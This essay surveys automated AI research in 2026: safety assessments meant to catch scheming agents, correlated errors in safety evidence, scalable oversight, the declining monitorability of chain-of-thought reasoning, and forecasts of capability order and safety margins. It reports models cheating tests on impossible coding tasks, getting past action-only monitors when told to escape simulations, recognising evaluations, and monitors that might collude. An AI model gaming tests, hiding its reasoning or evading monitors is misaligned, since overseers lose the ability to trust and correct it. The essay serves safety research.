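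Each round produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming. An agent is scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden goal. The estimate must show low risk and be calibrated, meaning that agents rated 99% safe are safe 99% of the time.

Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming and do not sabotage it. Their argument then runs as follows:

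1. Nobody can safely measure how a very capable agent would act when it could do serious harm, so researchers must judge its safety from proxies.
2. One proxy is not enough, so researchers must combine many results whose errors may be related.
3. Both judgments are hard to supervise, so some errors will pass human review.
4. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but here, as in Griffin's argument, the first sign of one could be the deployment of a dangerous system.
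5. Agents must therefore make these judgments reliably the first time. Training them on human approval won't achieve this, since approval does not show that a judgment is correct.

The plan also has to succeed repeatedly. If each assessment has a 1% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming agent, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake over ten generations is almost 10%. One mistake would undermine the later assessments, because a scheming agent would help write them.

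The third step applies to human research too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that errors will be harder to find when agents do it.

Training on reviewers' verdicts removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others. In a body of research with 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, reviewers who catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones would find 82 and miss 18. If training removed nine tenths of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, they would find about 9 and miss about 10. The number found would fall by 89%, but the number missed would fall by only 45%. If one in ten of the removed errors came back in a subtle form, reviewers would miss about 17, almost as many as before.

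Agents may make errors that no human colleague would make, so reviewers do not look for them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the purpose of the test to the model being tested.

Automated research is more correlated because copies of one model share weights, training data and the biases of whatever system rewarded them. A hundred papers by such copies may all contain the same mistake.

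Agents can produce far more papers than people can read carefully. More papers contain more errors in total, pressure reviewers to work quickly, and make it harder to see how results depend on each other.

**Arguments people cannot evaluate.** A case for the safety of a superhuman system might depend on concepts that no human reviewer understands.

The problem gets worse if agents also design the measures they optimise for, because a flaw in a measure affects every later result that relies on it.

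Current models make errors of the relevant kind. Bowkis and colleagues cite convincing but false mathematical proofs, and report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks. They acknowledge that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily. Wen and colleagues could readily understand their agents' methods, which also suggests that arguments beyond human understanding are a concern for later systems.

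The claim that errors are harder to find in AI research than in human research is so far a prediction. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing it by having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Repeating the experiment with errors hidden by human researchers would provide the comparison.

### Three tests that miss the same flaw

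Even if every paper is correct, people can go wrong in adding up the evidence. Consider a model with a dangerous flaw and three tests, each of which misses the flaw 10% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now let the tests share a defect that makes all of them fail together 5% of the time. Each test still misses 10% of flaws overall, so its miss rate when the defect is absent, q, must satisfy

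0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10,

which gives q ≈ 0.053. The chance that all three miss the flaw is then

0.05 + 0.95q³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5%.

This is 50 times the figure for independent tests, although each test looks exactly as reliable as before.

| Evidence | Chance that every test misses the flaw |
|---|---|
| Three independent tests | 0.1% |
| Three tests with the shared defect | 5.0% |
| Ten tests with the shared defect | 5.0% |
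| Three tests with the shared defect and one independent test | 0.5% |

Adding one test of a different kind reduces the risk tenfold, while adding seven more of the same kind barely reduces it. An automated loop makes it very easy to add tests of the same kind, because agents can produce many variations on an existing test.

The effect on the final verdict depends on how common the flaw is. If one model in five has the flaw and sound models always pass, a model that passes three independent tests has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of being flawed. If the tests share the defect, the chance is about 1 in 80. A company that assumed independence would therefore underestimate the chance of a flaw by a factor of about 50.

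Researchers can detect some shared defects by planting flaws and counting how many all the tests miss. Out of 1,000 planted flaws, three independent tests would all miss about 1, while tests with this defect would all miss about 50. But the defect may cause the tests to miss only flaws that arise naturally. For example, if a model can detect when researchers are testing it, all three tests may work on planted flaws and fail on a model that is hiding its intentions.

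Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rest on the same theory of how models form a personality. If the theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong. Such shared assumptions can be hard to see, and three results can depend on one another even when no two of them correlate. The dependencies may also change suddenly. Once a model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it could not becomes unreliable at once.

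An agent could pick out a few key papers to make the evidence easier to combine, but people would then have to trust its choice. Engineers who write safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) sometimes use networks of conditional probabilities to map how results depend on each other. These networks help when people know what the results have in common.

### How much of safety research is hard to check

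The final verdict is only a small part of safety research. In most projects, such as developing a better way to find planted flaws, other researchers can check the code, repeat the experiments and see whether the result is useful, as they do in other sciences.

In other fields besides alignment, the final answer also arrives too late to train an agent. Nobody can wait for a clinical trial before each update of an automated drug researcher. Even capabilities researchers often choose to improve a benchmark that turns out to mean little. AI companies therefore have strong commercial reasons to find ways of training research agents without immediate answers, and those methods could also help safety research.

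This reply seems right about most individual projects, although some intermediate judgments are also unreliable. For example, the safety researchers who compared proposals for the TASTE benchmark initially agreed with one another little more often than chance. The reply does not refute the central claim, because Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about drawing one verdict from many sound projects.

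Skill on easier tasks might carry over to that step. For example, researchers could train agents to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that they also become good at designing an experiment that reveals dishonesty. Bowkis and colleagues cite an interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggests more broadly that training on a growing range of mostly verifiable tasks will generalise to other fields.

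Models' ability to write well is only weak evidence for this, even though good writing has no exact definition. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people can judge writing fairly reliably, so models could have learned it directly from human feedback. Predicting the results of honesty tests has a different weakness, because an agent can predict them perfectly and still know little about honesty if the tests do not measure it well.

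Researchers can study this kind of transfer on questions that science has already settled. They could take a model whose training data ends before a certain date, train it on an easier task, and test whether its research judgments improve on questions answered since then. Success would show that the method worked for past questions, but not that it would work for systems unlike any studied so far.

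### Scalable oversight

Another option is to help people reach better verdicts. Scalable oversight methods let people supervise work they could not judge unaided, usually by breaking a hard question into easier ones. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides the point on which the systems disagree. In recursive reward modelling, people use AI assistants to help evaluate a stronger system's output, then use those evaluations to train the next assistant.

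Debate works best when the answer rests on a chain of deductions. If one step is false, the opposing system can point to it, and the judge needs to examine only that step. In a safety assessment, all ten papers may state their results and uncertainties correctly, and the mistake may lie in treating them as ten independent pieces of evidence, so the judge may have no false statement to examine.

Breaking the question into smaller ones does not remove the need for judgment either. One smaller question might be how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed small model reveals about the next large model, and experts may disagree about that too. Bowkis and colleagues think the method is still useful if people judge the smaller questions more reliably than the original, but they consider it an open question how often that is true in alignment research.

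One proposal is to test new oversight protocols on tasks that are easy for experts and hard for everyone else. Non-experts would use the protocol, and researchers would score their answers against the experts' to see whether it had helped. A loop could optimise for that score, so automated research may improve scalable oversight too.

Bowkis and colleagues also propose having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can read. A separate agent would then try to predict the original research's conclusions from those studies alone, and the score would be the accuracy of its predictions. This would reduce the volume of evidence, but a faithful summary of a hundred papers that share a false assumption would repeat it.

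### Why written reasoning helps, and what threatens it

Checking an agent is much easier if people can read how it reached its decisions. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer or act, and this text is called a chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains that a monitor that reads the chain of thought can be far more effective than one that sees only actions and outputs.

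Part of the reason is that models need written reasoning for difficult problems. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that without it, GPT-5.5 correctly answers about half of the questions that take people roughly three minutes. The length of question that the best models can answer at this rate has doubled about once a year since 2019, and at that pace it would take more than four years to reach an hour. If a model has to write down its plan for a long task, a monitor can read the plan.

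Researchers had warned that this advantage might not last. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, describes several ways in which training could make written reasoning less reliable. Rewarding the reasoning directly might teach a model to write reasoning that its graders prefer. Rewarding only the final answer could have a similar but weaker effect, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer.

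Another of its warnings is especially relevant to an automated loop. Developers may read a model's reasoning to find out how it cheated, repair the training environment and train again. If they repeat this over many runs, they tend to remove the kinds of cheating the model writes about and leave the kinds it does not. This selects against honest reasoning over time, even though no single run punishes it.

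### Visible reasoning in late 2026

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied two abilities that make monitoring harder: solving problems without written reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. They found that the first improves as a model's perplexity falls and with some changes to the network's design. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase the second.

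Perplexity is e raised to the power of a model's pretraining loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. When the agent with the ten-minute training script lowered the loss from 3.30 to 3.27, it lowered the perplexity from about 27.1 to 26.3. Pretraining loss, one of the most convenient scores for a research loop, is therefore also linked to a decline in monitorability.

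draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence of a strong correlation between low perplexity and the ability to work without written reasoning. The correlation holds across different models, so it does not show that every small improvement in loss makes a model harder to monitor. It does suggest that monitorability may be an eroded capability rather than a merely neglected one.

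Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to compare their models by perplexity and base shared safety standards on it. If the link to monitorability is reliable, outsiders could also use a company's published perplexity to estimate roughly when monitoring is likely to become less effective.

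Models' control over their written reasoning seems to have changed quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models had surprisingly little control, and even less after more post-training (the training that follows pretraining). By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can increase this control.

*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra can do much more without written reasoning than its predecessor and has much better control over what it writes. OpenAI attributed this to general capability gains rather than to the network's design or any direct training on the reasoning. The commentary adds that newer training data may include many descriptions of how companies monitor their models, a possible cause that OpenAI did not discuss.

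Tests by the British government's AI Security Institute support the general picture. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning. When told to escape from weakly protected simulations, they also more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. In the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than expected.

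These results mostly concern what models can do, and a model that can hide its reasoning may never do so. Wang and colleagues also call their two measures imperfect proxies. But finding nothing wrong in a model's written reasoning is weaker evidence of safety if the model could have done the same work without writing it down.

### Making models easier to monitor

A loop could also aim for monitorability directly. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model's written reasoning for being informative about its output. The measure is mutual information, which is how much the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the model's answer. The training uses no monitor, so the model gets no practice at fooling one.

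The method improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because training had compressed it or taught the model to evade a monitor. In models without such training, the method made unsafe answers easier to predict from the reasoning. This is good evidence that some of the decline is reversible, and that monitorability would not have to remain a neglected capability if companies chose to score it.

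However, a model's written reasoning can predict its answer without showing how the model reached it. Text that only stated the answer in advance would predict it perfectly. This matters more as models learn to do more of the work without writing it down, because the text may then match the answer but omit the steps a monitor needs to see.

Other methods could take over some of the work. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) assessed them using interviews with 25 experts. Monitoring actions alone works when a harmful action is obvious, but not when it looks like ordinary work. Reading a model's internal activity is promising, and companies have begun to use simple versions, but more advanced techniques are not yet ready for wide use where safety depends on them. Many of the experts thought training models to be more forthcoming, for example by confessing to misbehaviour,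 could become a central part of oversight with enough effort. They disagreed about whether this training would carry over to real use, since a model might learn to confess only where it expected training to reward confession.

Companies could at least measure the decline in a consistent way. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that they report an indicator for each of five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work. The last condition, that the monitor catches the harm, can fail because the monitor is too weak or because it colludes with the model it is watching. When several indicators worsen together, the earliest failure in the chain shows where monitoring first broke down. For example, a better monitor would not help if the model had stopped writing down the reasoning the monitor needed.

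## Forecasts of which capabilities come first

By late 2026, AI agents had become much faster at well-specified research and somewhat better at choosing experiments, while their written reasoning had become a less reliable guide to what they were doing. Most forecasts extend measurable trends. But predicting the order in which capabilities will improve also requires an assumption about the skills nobody scores, and much of the disagreement between forecasters comes from that assumption.

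Unscored skills may improve as fast as scored ones but start later. Nielsen (2026), in *What UX Tasks Will AI Be Able to Do, and When?*, predicts this for user-experience work, which means designing and testing products for the people who use them. Nielsen expects AI to master tasks sooner when their results are easier to verify, and to beat humans by 2030 at every task with a checkable result. People would still decide what is worth doing and get the team to agree on it.

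Unscored skills might improve more slowly than scored ones, rather than just starting later. Suppose scored skills rise by 3 points a year. If unscored skills rise just as fast but start a year later, they stay 3 points behind. If they start at the same time but rise by only 0.5 points a year, they are 2.5 points behind after one year and 10 points behind after four. The two cases look almost the same after one year, which is roughly as much data as forecasters have in 2026.

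### Ten research areas and seven factors

A forecaster spent about a week trying to predict the order in which ten areas of AI research, five in safety and five in capabilities, will speed up tenfold. At that speed, a year's work with AI achieves what would take ten years with current tools. The forecaster rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with 10 meaning easiest to speed up, and blended in ratings from three AI chatbots. The averages for the two groups are as follows.

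| Factor | Weight | Safety areas | Capabilities areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of feedback | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 |
| Need for labour rather than computing power | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 |
| Reliance on engineering rather than insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 |
| Shortness of tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 |
| Low risk that a scheming AI sabotages the work | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 |
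| Available training data | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 |
| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

Four of the five capabilities areas rank above every safety area. Agent scaffolding, another name for the harness, comes first with 7.35, followed by training and inference efficiency (7.09), data generation (6.22) and post-training (6.21). Tests for dangerous capabilities (5.93), AI control (5.78), which aims to contain models that may be misaligned, and interpretability (5.53), the study of what happens inside a network, come next. The fifth capabilities area, better pretraining algorithms, scores only 5.37 because testing them takes a lot of computing power. Scalable oversight (4.76) and alignment theory (4.04) are last.

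The forecaster asked readers to take these conclusions lightly and warned that they depend on the weights. The two most heavily weighted factors nearly cancel out. Better feedback puts capabilities research 4.1 points ahead, while its greater need for computing power puts it 3.6 points behind. Doubling the weight on computing power would shrink the overall gap from 1.24 points to 0.14. The predicted order therefore depends heavily on how much a shortage of computing power slows capabilities research. The forecaster also acknowledged that a general advance might speed up all ten areas at nearly the same time, which would make the order less important.

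OpenAI's figures from November 2026 complicate the ranking. Training and inference efficiency has the highest feedback rating of the ten, but inference coding was a weak area for OpenAI's agents. Agents could still speed this work up a great deal by doing the easier parts.

### Why alignment might fall behind

In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) argues for a similar order. Capabilities researchers have clear metrics to optimise, such as SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. The best public model solved about 20% of its tasks in 2024, and several passed 85% by early 2026. Alignment researchers want models to have properties, such as a willingness to accept correction, that are hard to define, let alone score.

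Models' awareness of being evaluated makes alignment scores even less reliable. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model mentioned being evaluated in about 1% of transcripts, while probes of its internal activity found signs of this awareness in 29%. Some alignment questions also have no counterpart in capabilities research, such as how a model should act when the people it answers to give it conflicting instructions.

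Any lag in alignment research would also make automated research harder to supervise. Companies hope to have AI systems oversee the work, and making those overseers trustworthy is one of the goals of alignment research.

Agents can exploit flaws in benchmarks, so Lermen goes too far in holding that a model cannot fake high performance on capability tests. A more serious problem for the argument is that loops have made quick progress on the parts of alignment research that have scores, such as the weak-to-strong problem and benchmarks of deception.

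Lermen acknowledges that some areas of alignment have benchmarks. As researchers build more of them, alignment work on known failures could keep pace with capabilities while work on conceptual questions and judgments of overall safety falls behind.

### From research skill to every other skill

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence. Its later model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), builds in a fixed order of milestones. The first is an automated coder, which can replace a company's whole coding staff. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the best human researcher in research taste. The third is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the last is superintelligence.

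Automated coding lets a company run its experiments sooner, until it runs short of computing power. From then on, most of the gains come from research taste, which helps the company learn more from each experiment. Progress can keep accelerating if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

The model tracks coding and research taste in some detail, but its step from research skill to general capability is described as "very rough". It also assumes that progress in data keeps up with progress in algorithms. In the model, skills outside AI research therefore emerge largely as a result of research skill. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, moved a personal median forecast from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for data shortages and mistakes in the model.

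Forecasts based on the model moved earlier during 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 because coding agents had improved faster than expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the timelines slightly and adopted a new starting point, how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

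The forecasts changed most in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI has accelerated progress to 1.7 times the historical pace, a level reached five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this much acceleration below 4%. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

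Lifland and colleagues estimated the date in several ways, most of which gave 2027. A straight-line extrapolation of research taste gives July or September 2027, and a similar extrapolation of how much of its research Anthropic has automated gives late 2027. Self-reported gains in researchers' speed give mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, the median was February 2027. Several of these methods use METR's report or Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

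Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR studied only AI research, so its findings don't show how quickly a superhuman AI researcher would lead to an AI that surpasses experts in everything else. Someone who already expected progress to stall at that step, for instance because data from other fields is scarce, has no reason to change their mind because of them.

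Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. If Anthropic's computing power for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, that alone would have made progress 1.24 times as fast. If AI made researchers seven times as fast, as one explanation of METR's estimate requires, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, which by Tadepalli's calculation implies a speedup of about 1.3 times.

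That comparison leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, so the full speedup must be larger, but 1.3 is still far below 7. The forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027 rests on disputed measurements, while the step from there to TED-AI has hardly been measured at all.

### TasteVal's trend in the AI Futures Model

Only some of the AI Futures Model's parameters come from data, so a measured trend in research taste is an attractive replacement for a guess. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best models' compute multiplier on TasteVal, their test of experiment choice, has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Using this trend in the AI Futures Model moves its median date for superintelligence from 2030.5 to 2028.9.

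This result is fragile because whoever runs the model has to choose a growth rate, and that rate is very uncertain. A multiplier that doubles every 3.0 months grows 16-fold in a year. At the ends of the confidence interval, 1.7 and 5.0 months, it grows about 130-fold and 5-fold. If it followed the slower trend in final scores, it would grow only 1.8-fold a year.

TasteVal also leaves out setting research directions, which the AI Futures Model counts as part of research taste. Using the TasteVal trend for all of research taste assumes that the unscored part improves as fast as the scored part, which is the point in dispute.

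### Splitting research taste into transfer and validity

*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), posted on LessWrong in November, drops that assumption. It adapts the AI Futures Model so that one part of research taste can improve more slowly than another. In this version, researchers find improvements in small experiments and then run the best one at full scale. *Transfer* is the share of the gain that remains at full scale. *Validity* is how well the measured gain tracks real value, such as a model's quality in actual use.

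Suppose a change raises a benchmark score by 10% in a small experiment, 80% of the gain survives at full scale, and half of what survives reflects real value. The real gain is then

10% × 0.8 × 0.5 = 4%.

If the researchers learned to pick only changes that transfer perfectly, the real gain would rise to 5% and could not go higher until validity improved. If they achieved perfect validity instead, the gain would rise to 8%.

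A company can check whether a change transfers by running it at full scale and measuring the result, though this is slow and expensive. More measurement does not help with validity, because the measurement itself is in doubt, so ronbodkin treats validity as a hard-to-supervise task.

In the AI Futures Model, research taste improves by 3 standard deviations for every year of progress at the 2025 pace. ronbodkin keeps that rate for transfer but lowers it to 0.5 for validity, which puts the arrival of TED-AI in February 2029. With a rate of 3 for both, TED-AI arrives in June 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's median of July 2027.

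A sixfold difference in the rate delays TED-AI by only 20 months because the rates are measured against research progress rather than calendar time. At the lower rate, gaining 1.5 standard deviations takes three years' worth of progress at the 2025 pace. If research is moving four times as fast by then, that takes nine calendar months. Slow improvement in validity therefore does not prevent TED-AI in this model, since gains in coding and transfer keep speeding up research.

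The 0.5 figure is an assumption, and nobody has measured the real rate. Some evidence suggests it is low. Baig and colleagues tested models on choosing between safety proposals, and almost all did little better than chance, however recent they were. In political economy, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions.

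Some evidence also supports Nielsen's pattern of a late start and an equal rate, since Claude Opus 5 kept its lead over Opus 4.5 when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score. But judging whether a metric is worth improving is closer to choosing a question, so the results on question choice seem more relevant to validity. Those results make a rate below 3 plausible but cannot show whether it is 0.5 or 2.

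### Practice without the outside world

Validity would improve if a loop could measure the effects of its changes in real use. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that without this feedback, a loop would appear to approach superintelligence while mainly improving at its own benchmarks.

Reed argues that models become good at what they can practise, but that for most work AI companies have only descriptions to train on. Programming is an exception because the code itself is a record of the work, whereas nobody leaves a comparable record of negotiating with a hostile militia or closing an investment round. Reed gives the example of the board game Dominion. Claude can write persuasively about its strategy because there is plenty of advice online, but it is not especially good at playing the game.

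Reed considers three ways in which an isolated loop might get around this. It could learn more from each example, but that doesn't help where there are no examples. It could simulate the missing experience, but then it would have to judge success at tasks it does not yet understand. Some of the information also does not exist until a product is on sale, because customers reveal what they want only by choosing. Or the loop could invent a method for learning on the job and acquire skills as it needed them. Reed replies that the loop would need a varied set of real problems to tell a good method from a bad one.

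The answer to the last point is not fully convincing. People also enter new occupations with little relevant experience, and many learn quickly. A method developed on a wide range of programming, mathematics and simulated work might carry over well enough that little further practice is needed. Reed doubts this because companies still seem to add skills one training environment at a time. But that observation is about current methods, and automated research is meant to find better ones.

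AI companies are also not isolated, because they sell their models and learn from how people use them. Reed accepts that deployment would supply the missing experience, so for a real company the argument implies slower progress outside AI research rather than none. How much slower depends on how fast customers adopt the models and how much data they agree to share.

Reed's argument implies that some of the five capabilities in an automated research loop would improve early and others late. Agents at an AI company can practise real AI research and eventually see which models turn out better, so their research judgment could improve well before their skill at running a factory or a government. They can also practise honest reporting wherever someone checks their reports against the logs. But even real use may come too late to provide safe practice at judging overall safety.

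### Faster tasks and faster progress

Kirgis, Kapoor and their colleagues, whose agent wrote the two rejected papers, doubt that optimising verifiable tasks will bring broad, explosive progress. Arvind Narayanan shares this doubt. In a note on Anthropic's chart of how much research it has automated, he expects AI to take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would keep the work between the tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise, and that work would limit the overall pace.

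Software development provides a precedent. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but according to Narayanan they release software only moderately faster, and the benefits for users are unclear. Science has a similar problem, since individual researchers have become more productive while collective progress has slowed by most measures. Narayanan thinks AI could make this worse, because researchers who all use the same few models may have similar ideas.

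Narayanan sets aside the poor judgment that agents showed in the group's own experiments, because newer models may soon do better. So the argument does not depend on agents staying bad at open-ended research.

The main evidence against Narayanan's prediction comes from Anthropic, whose models have been improving substantially faster even though people still did the work between the tasks. Narayanan could reply that the acceleration shows up mainly on benchmarks and that true progress becomes clear only in hindsight. That may be right, but it makes the prediction hard to test. If people move on to new work whenever AI takes over a task, almost any amount of automation is consistent with the theory.

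### Disagreements that new data may not settle

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, ran into the same difficulty at a workshop in July 2025. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways participants pictured automated research, each with a different future for the skills AI lacks.

- In an explosion, faster progress soon overcomes whatever AI still finds difficult, and the gains compound.
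- In a fizzle, AI does more and more of the research, but each round of work yields too little to keep progress accelerating.
- Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, the parts of research that AI cannot do limit the pace of the whole.
- In an expanding pie, researchers keep discovering new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, so people remain central even if progress is rapid.

People who hold one of these views can usually explain away evidence for another. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, those who expected slow progress blamed a lack of general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools that someone would soon improve. Similarly, some people see a rising share of automated tasks as the start of an explosion, while others see it as a sign that the easy tasks are running out.

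The workshop identified some useful measurements. One is how much data a model needs to learn an unfamiliar task. If that amount falls as companies automate their research, skill at AI research should spread more easily to other fields. Another is how quickly models progress from engineering to running experiments, then to proposing ideas, and finally to setting strategy. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the last two. TasteVal and the proposal comparisons by Baig and colleagues have since covered part of proposing ideas, but setting strategy still has no good test. Evidence of how well models set strategy may appear only shortly before full automation.

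The date a forecaster gives says little about which capabilities they expect first. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. These forecasts are for AI as a whole, so two people could agree on 2030 and still disagree about whether good judgment or honest reporting will come before superintelligence.

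### The direction of past errors

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of predictions about AI. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

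Some of the errors were large. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies passed that in July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of that year, but models reached 94% in September.

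The *AI 2027* scenario, by contrast, was too fast at first. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. By November 2026, however, AI-driven acceleration was ahead of the scenario, so a forecast can apparently be too fast on one quantity and too slow on another.

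Todd's results cover revenue and benchmark scores, which companies can measure and work towards. They don't show whether forecasts of unscored skills, such as research judgment and oversight, are also too slow. Those skills are hard to measure, which makes it difficult both to grade forecasts about them and to improve them with an automated loop.

The predictions that Kirgis and colleagues collected from their collaborators are a small exception. The collaborators underestimated the agent's engineering but not its research. This suggests that forecasters can underestimate scored skills without underestimating the others, though two papers are too few to show that the collaborators were too optimistic about research quality.

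### What would count against each forecast

Some of these forecasts state the order in which capabilities will improve, while others imply an order through their assumptions. Each forecast would be hard to reconcile with at least one possible observation.

| Forecast | Assumption about unscored skills | Order | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of ten research areas | Poor feedback slows them down | Agent scaffolding and efficiency first, most safety research later, alignment theory last | Interpretability or scalable oversight speeds up tenfold before most capabilities research does |
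| Lermen | They stay hard to define and verify | Capabilities before alignment | Alignment research without benchmarks speeds up as much as capabilities research |
| Lifland and colleagues | They follow from research skill | Coding, then research taste, then everything else in quick succession | AI replaces human AI researchers, but other expert work shows no similar jump in the next few years |
| ronbodkin | Judgment of validity improves at a sixth of the rate of other research taste | Speed and transfer first, validity later | Models get better at spotting misleading metrics as fast as they get better at predicting full-scale results |
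| Reed | They need practice in the real world | Coding and AI research first, other fields as companies deploy AI in them | A model trained without new data from a field outperforms its experts in real work |
| Narayanan | People keep the work that nobody can specify | Specified tasks first, the work between them last or never | A company takes people out of the work between tasks, and its progress does not slow |
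| Nielsen | They improve at the same rate after a later start | Cheaply verified tasks first, other checkable tasks a fixed time later | The gap between easily verified and hard-to-verify tasks widens year after year |

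## What the order of improvement means for safety margins

The order in which capabilities improve affects safety because a company needs its safety methods ready before it has the models that require them. The safety margin is the distance between the capability level that existing safety methods can handle and the level that models have reached. If agents learn to run experiments a year before they learn to check them, the company's checks will be too weak for its models during that year.

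In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops that affect the safety margin. In the capability loop, AI systems help build more capable ones, which raises the capability frontier, the level of the most powerful system a developer has built. In the safety loop, AI systems that people can use safely help them handle stronger systems, which raises the safety range, the highest level the developer knows how to make safe. The margin is positive while the safety range is above the frontier. Carlsmith is most worried about a future in which AI greatly speeds up capabilities research while safety research still depends on people, who are slow and scarce.

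The safety loop is at a disadvantage because it requires safe access to the AI systems doing the work. Once frontier models pass the safety range, a company has to do its safety research with older models or accept the risk of using its strongest ones, while its capabilities teams may keep using the newest models.

### How long a margin lasts

Both levels can share one unit, a year of progress at the pace that held before AI did much of the research. Suppose the margin starts at M years, the frontier rises by c of these units each calendar year, and the safety range rises by s. After t calendar years,

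margin = M − (c − s)t.

If c is larger than s, the margin runs out after M/(c − s) years.

| Pace of capabilities (c) | Pace of safety (s) | How long a one-year margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 12 months |
| 2 | 1.5 | 24 months |
| 3 | 1 | 6 months |
| 2 | 2 | It does not shrink |

METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before suggests that c is about 2, at least on well-specified tasks. Nobody has published a comparable estimate of s, though the time available depends just as much on it. Speeding up safety from 1 to 1.5 doubles that time, and so does slowing capabilities from 2 to 1.5.

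The order of improvement affects the safety margin even when total progress is the same. Suppose two companies each start with a margin of one year, and each makes three years' worth of progress in both capabilities and safety over the next two years. One company starts by automating capabilities research, so capabilities advance by two years' worth in the first year and one in the second, while safety advances by one and then two. Its margin falls to zero after 12 months. The other starts with safety research, and its margin rises to two years over the same period. Both end with a one-year margin, but the company that started with capabilities would have seen its margin fall below zero if it had begun with even slightly less than it thought.

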